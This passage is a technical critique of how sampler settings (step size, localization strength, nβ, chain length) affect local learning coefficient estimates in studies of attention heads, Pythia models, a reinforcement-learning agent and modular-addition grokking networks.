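On a quadratic loss, the stiffest direction limits the step size, and no direction within a head can be stiffer than the stiffest one in the whole network. A step size that is stable for the full network is therefore stable for each head. The reverse doesn't hold, and some heads are stable at much larger step sizes than others. A head compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of its query and key matrices. As in the two-weight linear network, scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor can change the curvature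 without changing the function. Two heads that compute the same function can therefore need different step sizes, and so can one head at two checkpoints if training has changed the relative scale of its matrices.

Wang and colleagues also vary the data. For example, they sample a head using computer code for both the gradient and the recorded loss. This changes the curvature again. Also, the network was trained on general text, so even its final weights are probably not a minimum of the loss on code, and a slope at w* lowers the estimate.

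### One setting for sixteen heads

Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues, with eight heads in each layer. They list one setting, with no exceptions for particular heads or checkpoints: ε = 0.001, nβ = 30, γ = 200, and 4 chains of 200 draws without burn-in. They say that tuning is important for LLC results, whereas their estimates of the total curvature hardly depended on the settings of the method used to compute them.

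The estimates for heads with the same function followed similar curves over training, and an automatic clustering of the curves matched a classification based on what the heads do. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps between them). Clusters fitted to one training run also mostly applied to three others.

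Using one setting gives every head the same nβ and γ, which is necessary for comparing them, but their numerical errors can still differ. By the quadratic formulas, a direction contributes half its share at a curvature of 6.7 and becomes unstable at about 127. Between these curvatures, the step-size error grows from 11% to infinity.

This error can change the order of two heads. Suppose head A has 100 directions with a curvature of 10, head B has 60 with a curvature of 50, and all their other directions are flat.

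| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | 50 | 30 |
| Perfect sampler, γ = 200 and nβ = 30 | 30 | 26 |
| SGLD at ε = 0.001 | 34 | 46 |
| SGLD at ε = 0.0001, long chain | 30 | 28 |

All of these chains are stable and would produce level traces. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values but have reason to believe the order of the heads is right. The example shows that a shared setting isn't enough to ensure the right order. Repeating the final estimates with a smaller step would test the order and take little compute.

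The order has some independent support. Ranking the heads by how much the loss rose when a head's output was replaced with its output on a different input gave much the same order as the LLC estimates. Ranking them by total curvature also gave a similar order, but this is weaker support, because with localization this strong the LLC estimate partly measures total curvature.

Their curvature measurements also suggest that ε = 0.001 is large for this network. They estimate that the full model's largest curvature peaked at about 5,000 during training, although it was usually much smaller. On a quadratic loss with their nβ, a direction with that curvature needs a step size below 0.00003. That direction may lie mostly outside the attention heads, and the curvature estimate is rough because it used only three data samples. But if a head does contain such a direction at some checkpoint, its chain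 overshoots along it until it reaches a flatter region, and the loss trace may spike.

### Ordinary and scaled steps on the same head

*From Global to Local*, by Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland, compares ordinary SGLD with RMSPropSGLD, which gives each weight its own step size based on its recent gradients. They trained a four-layer attention-only transformer on text and estimated the LLC of single heads at checkpoints throughout training. They ran both samplers at step sizes ε = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, and each curve took about 15 minutes on a TPU. The published curves are for the second head in the third layer.

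- **LLC curves.** With scaled steps, the curves over training were consistent across a wider range of step sizes. With ordinary SGLD, they changed with the step size.
- **Loss traces.** The scaled sampler's traces had far fewer spikes.
- **Failure.** When the step was too large, the scaled sampler returned NaN, the computer's code for an invalid number. Ordinary SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate with no obvious warning.

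Hitchcock and Hoogland count the NaN failures as an advantage, which is reasonable for a sweep over many heads. A script can find every NaN in 1,600 results, but a wrong value that looks normal gets plotted with the rest.

The comparison covers only one head of one small model, whose true LLC is unknown, and the description doesn't give γ, nβ or the chain length. If all the chains had the same number of steps, some of the disagreement between the ordinary SGLD curves could come from chains with small steps not having converged, rather than from large steps being inaccurate. The same ε also produces different actual step lengths in the two samplers, so one can compare the widths of their stable ranges but not their results at the same ε.

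Consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate either. On small linear networks with known coefficients, the scaled sampler systematically overestimated the LLC at typical minima, where ordinary SGLD was accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimation.

### Why one head can fail silently

Divergence is harder to detect when sampling a single attention head than when sampling a whole network, where the loss usually explodes. The rest of the network stays fixed, which limits how much the head can raise the loss. Many transformers also use layer normalization, which limits the loss further by rescaling the activations to a standard size before the output. Even if the head is completely scrambled, the loss trace may level off as if the chain had converged.

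Ablating a head, which means removing its contribution, provides a check on its LLC estimate. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss along the chain. If this is larger than the rise from ablating the head, the sampled networks predict worse on average than the network without that head, and the chain is no longer sampling the neighbourhood of the trained weights. For example, at nβ = 30, a head whose removal raises the loss by 0.2 should have an estimate below 6.

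A cruder check is to compare the estimate with half the number of weights, which the LLC can't exceed. A head in either of these two models has about 32,800 weights, so an estimate above 16,400 must be wrong. On linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the scaled sampler's estimates jumped far above this kind of limit when the step was too large, so such failures can be detected even when the sampler doesn't return a NaN.

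### How the scaling works

For each weight i, the scaled sampler keeps a running average of its squared loss gradient gᵢ and uses it to set that weight's step size:

$$v_i \leftarrow b\,v_i + (1-b)\,g_i^2, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{v_i}+a}$$

The two new settings are b, which controls how slowly old gradients lose weight in the average, and a, which prevents division by a number close to zero. When the chain enters a steep region, the gradients grow and the steps shrink, which is probably why the traces have fewer spikes.

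The quadratic loss shows why the range of usable step sizes widens. Suppose each weight is its own direction, the case in which separate step sizes help most, and γ and a are negligible. The typical gradient is then proportional to √h, whether it comes from the chain's movement or from minibatch noise. The step εᵢ is therefore proportional to 1/√h, so the product of step and stiffness, which determines stability, is proportional to √h instead of h. If a head's largest curvature rises 100-fold during training, the largest stable ε falls 100-fold for ordinary SGLD but only 10-fold for the scaled version. The gap between the fastest and slowest directions shrinks in the same way.

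So the scaling makes ε easier to choose, but not γ or nβ, and one still has to check that the chain is long enough.

The localization strength γ keeps its meaning because εᵢ multiplies the loss gradient, the pull towards w* and the variance of the noise. If the εᵢ were constant, the chain would sample the same localized posterior as ordinary SGLD, apart from step-size error. But they change as the chain moves, so exact sampling would need a correction term. Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode doesn't include one, so some bias remains.

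Scaling changes the meaning of ε, which was the variance of the added noise and is now only a common factor in it. For a weight with √v + a = 0.01, the noise has 100 times the variance, so noise alone moves the weight ten times as far in the same number of steps. If an ordinary chain stayed near w* only because it was short, the scaled chain may move away from w* at the same ε and γ.

Large steps on flat weights can also make the localization term itself unstable. A weight with almost no gradient has a step size of up to ε/a, and the pull towards w* overshoots without limit once εᵢγ exceeds 4. To rule this out, one needs

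$$a > \frac{\varepsilon\gamma}{4}$$

With γ = 200, a must be above 0.05 at ε = 0.001 and above 0.15 at ε = 0.003 to meet this condition. Violating it is one possible cause of the sudden failures at large step sizes.

The constant b matters most in short chains. In the pseudocode, v starts at 1 for every weight. If b is 0.99 and a weight's gradients are tiny, √v is still about 0.4 after 200 steps. With gradients around 0.001, the starting value takes well over 1,000 steps to fade. Until then, nearly all the weights have similar step sizes, and the sampler behaves much like ordinary SGLD. Anyone who uses scaled steps in a chain of 200 steps should therefore check what value v starts at in their software and how far the step sizes have adapted.

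### A reinforcement-learning agent

The 2026 study *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also uses a preconditioned sampler, but replaces the loss with the regret (the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's). The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers that moves a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The estimates rose sharply whenever the agent switched to a better strategy. For the first strategy, moving up or left at random, they averaged 28.4 with a spread of 5.7 over 25 training runs. Since an episode's reward is at most 1, the regret can't rise by more than 1, so nβ must have been at least 28. In the final phase the estimate fell gradually in every run, while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The study attributes this to a change in how the weights represent the strategy. The sampler could also contribute,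 because gradients often shrink as an agent becomes more certain of its actions, and smaller gradients mean larger scaled steps. Repeating the estimates for the final phase with a different ε would help to separate the two explanations.

### Step sizes across the Pythia models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates the LLC of whole Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, again with scaled steps. Every model has the same γ = 300, nβ = 30, 4 chains and batches of 32 sequences. The step size is smaller for larger models, and models with a billion weights or more get half as many steps. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

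The last two columns of the table use the quadratic formulas for a weight that doesn't affect the loss. These formulas assume ordinary steps of size ε, so the values are only a rough guide for a scaled sampler.

| Pythia models | Step size ε | Steps | Relaxation time in steps | Share of final variance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 200 | 3 | 100% |
| 31M and 70M | 0.0003 | 200 | 11 | 100% |
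| 160M and 410M | 0.0001 | 200 | 33 | over 99% |
| 1B and 1.4B | 0.00003 | 100 | 111 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 0.00001 | 100 | 333 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 0.000003 | 100 | 1,111 | 9% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of weights grows about 490-fold and ε falls 333-fold, so the step size is roughly inversely proportional to model size. This scaling may be a useful starting point for a sweep on a new model, but the number of steps would have to grow as ε falls, and in these experiments it shrinks. In the small models, the spring limits how far a flat weight moves. In the 6.9B model, the chain ends long before the spring limits the movement, and the weight stays as close to w* as if γ were about 3,500. Using the same γ therefore doesn't make estimates comparable between model sizes. Comparing checkpoints of one model is safer because they share the step size and the chain length.

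The estimates mostly rose smoothly over training, except in the models from 14M to 70M, which had the largest step sizes. The paper excludes the 14M model's last checkpoint from most comparisons because its estimate was extremely large. The suggested explanation is unstable training. This is plausible because the paper's quantization method also failed at that checkpoint, but a run with a smaller ε would show whether the sampler was partly responsible.

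Because the true LLC is unknown, the paper tests the estimates by comparing them with how far each checkpoint can be compressed. It rounds the weights to a limited number of values and finds how many are needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. This number increased linearly with the LLC estimate over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98 on the checkpoints included in the fits. The agreement is encouraging, but some correlation is expected because both quantities rise during training. The paper's theory also predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of values), not with the number of values itself.

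The estimates are in the hundreds, which is a bigger concern. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. For a checkpoint with a loss of 2.5, an estimate of 250 at nβ = 30 would mean that the loss rises by about 8.3 on average, so the average draw predicts no better than chance. Ji and colleagues found the same kind of damage in Pythia-1B. The estimates may still reflect a real property of the checkpoints, as the compression results suggest, but they involve much larger changes to the network than a compression test with a tolerance of 0.5 allows.

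## Modular addition: comparing models under fixed and retuned settings

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed prime p. Networks trained on some of the possible pairs often fit those pairs early but start to get the rest right only much later, a delay known as grokking.

Researchers use LLC estimates to compare networks before and after grokking, and to compare networks of different widths. They can use the same sampler settings for every network or tune the settings for each one. In one 2026 study with fixed settings, the estimates grew with network width, while in another that retuned the settings for each network, they showed no trend. The two studies also used different networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result directly shows how the LLC depends on width.

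### One network at many values of γ

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, which found the log-linear relation described earlier between γ and the estimate, uses networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Varying only γ and ε changed the estimate for one trained network by orders of magnitude.

On a quadratic loss, lowering γ raises the estimate mainly through directions with curvature near γ/(nβ). The loss already confines the chain in stiffer directions, and extra room in flat ones doesn't raise the loss. The study's explanation by volume is therefore incomplete. The spring alone confines d weights to a volume proportional to γ^(−d/2), which grows enormously as γ falls, but only some of the directions contribute much to the rise in the estimate.

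The slope of such a plot has a useful meaning. Let xᵢ = nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ) be the fraction of the pull in direction i that comes from the loss, so that the estimate is ½Σxᵢ. Then

$$\frac{d\log\hat\lambda}{d\log\gamma} = -\frac{\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)}{\sum_i x_i}$$

This slope is minus the spring's average share of the pull, with each direction weighted by its contribution to the estimate. A slope near 0 means the spring hardly matters, and a slope near −1 means it supplies almost all of the pull. The estimate can therefore never change by a larger factor than γ does. The study's text gives no slopes, but estimates that vary by orders of magnitude suggest that the spring was strong over much of the γ range, unless that range was extremely wide.

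Because of this sensitivity, the study requires constant settings for comparisons. Its main experiments use ε = 0.0001, nβ = 30 and γ = 5, with 3 chains of 100 burn-in steps and 600 draws. If each draw is one step, a chain runs for 700 steps, well short of the roughly 2,000 that a spring with γ = 5 needs to take effect at this ε, so the chain length has to stay constant too.

### Growth with width under fixed settings

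For a typical solution that generalizes, the study derives an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, only 512 less than half the number of weights. The estimates did grow linearly with both p and K.

At nβ = 30, an estimate of 80,896 would mean that the average loss rises by about 2,700. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 0.5 per example, so if the recorded loss is an average over examples, any estimate above 15 means that the sampled networks do worse on average than one that always outputs zero. No chain could reach the theoretical value at this nβ and still be near the trained network.

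Because of this kind of problem, the study interprets the estimates only up to an unknown scale factor. The linear growth supports the formula only if that factor is the same at every width. It would be the same if each additional hidden unit added the same mix of curvatures. But the total curvature would then grow linearly too, so an estimate that mostly measured curvature would produce the same straight line.

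### Different settings for different experiments

Lakkapragada used one setting per experiment in the December 2025 study that also followed toy models of superposition. The step size ε ranged from 0.00001 for autoencoders to 0.003 for modular addition, and the chains had between 400 and 2,000 steps. The localization strength γ was 5 for modular addition and 1 for the other experiments. The table of settings doesn't include nβ.

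These differences don't affect comparisons within one experiment. For modular addition, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after grokking with the same settings. Each of the trends with polynomial degree, matrix rank and autoencoder size also comes from a single setting.

This affects comparisons between experiments, such as comparing the size of the autoencoder estimates with that of the estimates for linear networks, whose chains had the same number of steps but a step size 100 times larger. Lakkapragada tested the hypothesis linking transition times to free energy, nL + λ log n, on both modular addition and the toy models. The strength of the fitted relation depends on the scale of the estimates, so it isn't comparable between the two tests.

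The absolute size of the estimate can matter even within one test, because the free energy adds it to the loss. If the estimates are a tenth of the true LLC, complexity gets a tenth of its proper weight. In modular addition this error mostly rescales the result, since the training loss is close to zero before and after grokking. In the toy models the loss drops at every transition, so the error could change which transition has the larger drop in free energy.

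A fixed γ also affects comparisons with theory, as two experiments illustrate. Both used ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 2,000 steps. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and rank r, the curve fitted to the estimates was −0.429r² + 87.3r, plus any constant, while theory gives −0.5r² + 100r, so the estimates were roughly 12% too low. For polynomials of degree up to 1,000, the estimates were below the theoretical value of about half the degree, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval.

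Lakkapragada attributes the low polynomial estimates to degeneracy, on the grounds that different coefficients may give the same function on a restricted interval. But two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points, so they differ on every interval. (With 500 training examples, real degeneracy in the training loss begins only at degree 500.)

Soft directions are a better explanation. If the inputs are uniform between −c and c, the curvature of the mean squared error along the coefficient of xⁱ is 2c²ⁱ/(2i + 1). For x¹⁰ this is 0.095 at c = 1, 0.0003 at c = 0.75 and 9 × 10⁻⁸ at c = 0.5. With γ = 1 and nβ = 80, Watanabe's value for 500 examples, this coefficient alone would contribute 0.44, 0.01 and almost nothing to the estimate, although its contribution to the true LLC is ½ in all three cases.

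### A calibration gate for retuned settings

Shirodkar and Narayanan retuned their settings by trying every combination of five step sizes and five values of γ at one checkpoint, with nβ set by devinterp's batch-size rule. They ran 4 chains for each of the 25 combinations. They discarded the first 100 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 1,000, which gave 100 draws per chain and took 4,400 steps per combination.

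Among the settings that passed two tests, they chose the one with the lowest coefficient of variation. They name the statistics without giving formulas, but the usual definitions are as follows.

- R-hat is another name for the Gelman–Rubin statistic. If V is the variance of the chain averages, W the average variance within a chain and T the number of draws per chain, it is √((T − 1)/T + V/W). It had to be at most 1.10.
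- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. The lag-1 version is T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between successive draws. It had to be at least 25 per chain, so with 100 draws ρ could be at most 0.6.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean, presumably taken here over the four chains.

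With 100 draws, an R-hat of 1.10 allows the chain averages to have a standard deviation almost half as large as the standard deviation within a chain. This is strict enough for a large estimate. For example, on a quadratic loss with a weak spring, an estimate of 600 comes with a standard deviation of about 24 within a chain, so the chain averages may have a standard deviation of about 12, or 2% of the estimate.

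Minibatch noise in the recorded loss makes both tests easier to pass. The noise increases W, which lowers R-hat, and it is independent from draw to draw, which lowers ρ. A chain that fails with exact losses can therefore pass with noisy losses recorded at the same weights.

The final choice favours strong localization because it makes the samples in a chain decorrelate in fewer steps. The same number of steps then contains more independent draws, so the chains vary less. Strong localization also suppresses some directions, but it does so in every chain, so this doesn't increase the coefficient of variation.

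Chance also affects which setting is chosen, because a standard deviation calculated from only four chains is very uncertain. If 25 settings were equally good, the smallest of their measured standard deviations would typically be about a third of the true value. The choice between γ = 300 and γ = 1,000 can therefore be partly due to chance, yet on a quadratic loss it can change the estimate by a factor of up to 3.3.

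### Why chains can agree too early

As with the regression transformers, a low R-hat is weak evidence of convergence when all the chains start at w*. The chains have different noise but the same expected loss at every step, so if they are too short, their estimates are all too low by about the same amount.

A hypothetical network made of 1,000 copies of the two-direction quadratic loss has an LLC of 1,000, and the exact posterior at γ = 0.01 and nβ = 100 gives 955. With ε = 0.001, 4,000 steps and a burn-in of 2,500, the estimate is about 650. The chain averages differ by only about 6, because the random errors of so many directions mostly cancel. R-hat is about 1.02, and keeping every tenth step gives an effective sample size of about 40 out of 150 draws. The chains therefore pass both tests even though the estimate is a third too low.

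The effective sample size does not reveal the problem because most of the fluctuations come from stiff directions, which decorrelate quickly and hide how slowly the soft directions move.

Shirodkar and Narayanan also run a chosen setting about nine times longer to see whether the estimate changes, which would catch this error. In the example, the longer run, with a proportionally longer burn-in, would raise the estimate from 650 to about 950. This check is the most informative part of the procedure, although it can't reveal directions that the localization term suppresses.

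### A width sweep with no trend

Shirodkar and Narayanan applied the procedure to a single-block transformer that learns modular addition with p = 97. They trained 30 copies at each of four widths, and 101 of the 120 networks grokked. They tuned ε and γ once for each width, and all four settings passed the tests and the longer check.

The last two columns of the table use the quadratic formulas to show what a direction of the same curvature would contribute at each width. They assume the sampler used the training batch size of 512, which gives nβ = 82.

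| Width | Step size ε | γ | Mean LLC estimate | Contribution at curvature 1 | Contribution at curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | 821 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 517 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 666 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 300 | 627 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

The rank correlation between width and estimate was −0.10. To test whether the chains were too short, Shirodkar and Narayanan repeated the estimates for five networks of width 128 with 36,800 steps instead of 4,400. The standard deviation from sampling fell from 15.9 to 10.6, but the standard deviation between networks fell only from 80.1 to 75.9. They conclude that differences between random initializations, not sampling error, prevent the estimates from distinguishing the widths.

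The rerun makes sampling noise an unlikely cause. But differences between initializations mostly average out over about 25 networks per width. At width 128, a standard deviation of 80 gives a standard error of the mean of only about 16. Estimates proportional to width would grow eightfold from the narrowest network to the widest, which would be easy to see. The means differ by more than such errors would explain, so the estimates lack a trend but aren't really constant.

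The rerun also can't rule out excessive localization, since at ε = 0.001 and γ = 300 the sampler relaxes in about three steps even along a flat direction.

The different settings could have hidden a trend with width. Under the quadratic formulas, a direction of the same curvature contributes two to three times as much to the estimate in the two wider networks as in the narrower ones. Lowering γ from 1,000 to 300 for the narrower networks could only raise their estimates, so the estimates would probably decline with width instead of staying flat.

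A more basic problem is that the chains may have destroyed the trained solution at every width. Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the rise in average loss. With sampling batches of 512, nβ is 82, so an estimate of 666 means that the average loss rises by 8.1, while guessing uniformly among 97 answers gives a loss of only 4.6. All four mean estimates imply a rise above 4.6, the lowest by more than a third. If the sampler did use batches of 512, the estimates may mostly reflect how badly a scrambled transformer performs, which could easily be unrelated to width. A larger batch would give a higher nβ and a smaller rise in loss, so the average sampled loss has to be checked directly.

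The LLC itself may also barely change with width, for example because wider networks learn the same algorithm and leave the extra weights unused. The sweep can't distinguish this from the other explanations. A better test would use the same nβ and γ at all four widths and first confirm that the sampled networks still do modular addition.

### What each policy keeps constant

With fixed settings, all models have the same nβ and γ, but the spring can suppress a large part of one model's directions and hardly any of another's. Suppose a stiff model has 60 directions with curvature 10 (LLC 30) and a soft model has 100 directions with curvature 0.1 (LLC 50). At nβ = 30, a perfect sampler gives the following estimates, each shown with the slope from the earlier formula.

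| γ | Stiff model | Slope | Soft model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.7 | −0.14 | 2.8 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 29.5 | −0.02 | 18.8 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 0.00 | 42.9 | −0.14 |
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 0.00 | 49.2 | −0.02 |

At γ = 5, the estimates put the models in the wrong order. Using the same γ for both models or running longer chains doesn't prevent this. The estimates could differ even if the two models computed the same function with differently scaled weights, since scaling changes the curvature but not the LLC.

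Retuning γ can correct the distortion or make it worse. With γ = 50 for the stiff model and γ = 0.5 for the soft one, the spring supplies 14% of the pull in both, and the estimates of 25.7 and 42.9 are each 14% too low. Swapping the two values of γ gives estimates of 30.0 and 2.8. So retuning helps if it gives the spring a similar share of the pull in every model. Choosing the setting with the lowest coefficient of variation isn't designed to equalize that share.

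I think fixed nβ and γ are the better default. They can mislead, but the reader knows which distribution each estimate describes, and the errors come from the models' curvatures rather than from a noisy choice among 25 settings. Shirodkar and Narayanan also preferred a transferred setting for their three-matrix linear networks, partly because it gave the smallest drift with width. That is a weaker reason, because it means choosing the calibration by how closely the result matches an expected constant.

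### Intermediate policies

One can keep nβ and γ fixed and retune only ε. This leaves the target distribution unchanged, so estimates made with different step sizes should agree once the chains are accurate. The number of steps and the burn-in have to grow as ε shrinks, or the chains with small steps won't have time to explore directions of low curvature. Step-size error can still differ between models. At γ = 300 and nβ = 82, a direction with a curvature of 10 contributes 39% too much at ε = 0.001 and 3% too much at ε = 0.0001. If compute allows, it is simpler to give every model the smallest step size that any of them needs.

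Reporting a sweep over γ often takes less compute than retuning. The 25-setting grid takes 110,000 steps per model, while three values of γ at 4,400 steps each take 13,200. The slope shows how much each estimate depends on localization strength. In the example at γ = 5, the soft model's slope of −0.63 suggests that its estimate would rise a lot with weaker localization, whereas the stiff model's estimate has nearly settled. A comparison between two models is much safer if they have similar slopes and keep their order throughout the sweep.

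*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends estimating the LLC at several values of nβ, fitting a straight line to the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept as the LLC. This corrects for the logarithmic factor in the volume law, but not for the localization term or for a loss whose shape changes with height above the minimum. For the mixed quadratic and quartic direction from the earlier discussion of temperature, the estimates at nβ = 30 and 10,000 were 0.25 and 0.32. The line through them has an intercept of 0.36, which is closer to the true value of 0.5 but still well below it.

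Some comparisons need only a ranking, which can stay the same even when the settings change a lot. Shirodkar and Narayanan report that all three of their calibrations ranked the three-matrix linear networks in the same order, although the estimates differed by a factor of about 100. But this agreement doesn't show that the networks were ranked by LLC, because the estimates rose with width in all three calibrations while the exact global coefficient stayed at 200. The ranking may instead reflect some other property, such as total curvature.

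The shape of the LLC curve over training is another relative measure. In the grokking experiments with fixed settings, the estimate, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the unseen pairs improved. This is interesting even if the scale is wrong, because the sampler used only training data. Total curvature followed a similar curve until grokking was over, but then rose while the LLC estimate kept falling, so the estimate was not just measuring total curvature.

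The study interprets the late fall as a simpler solution whose remaining directions have become sharper. With γ and chain length fixed, some directions may instead have become softer without becoming degenerate, and so stopped contributing to the estimate. A second curve with a smaller γ and much longer chains could help distinguish these explanations, because soft directions would contribute again and truly flat ones would not.
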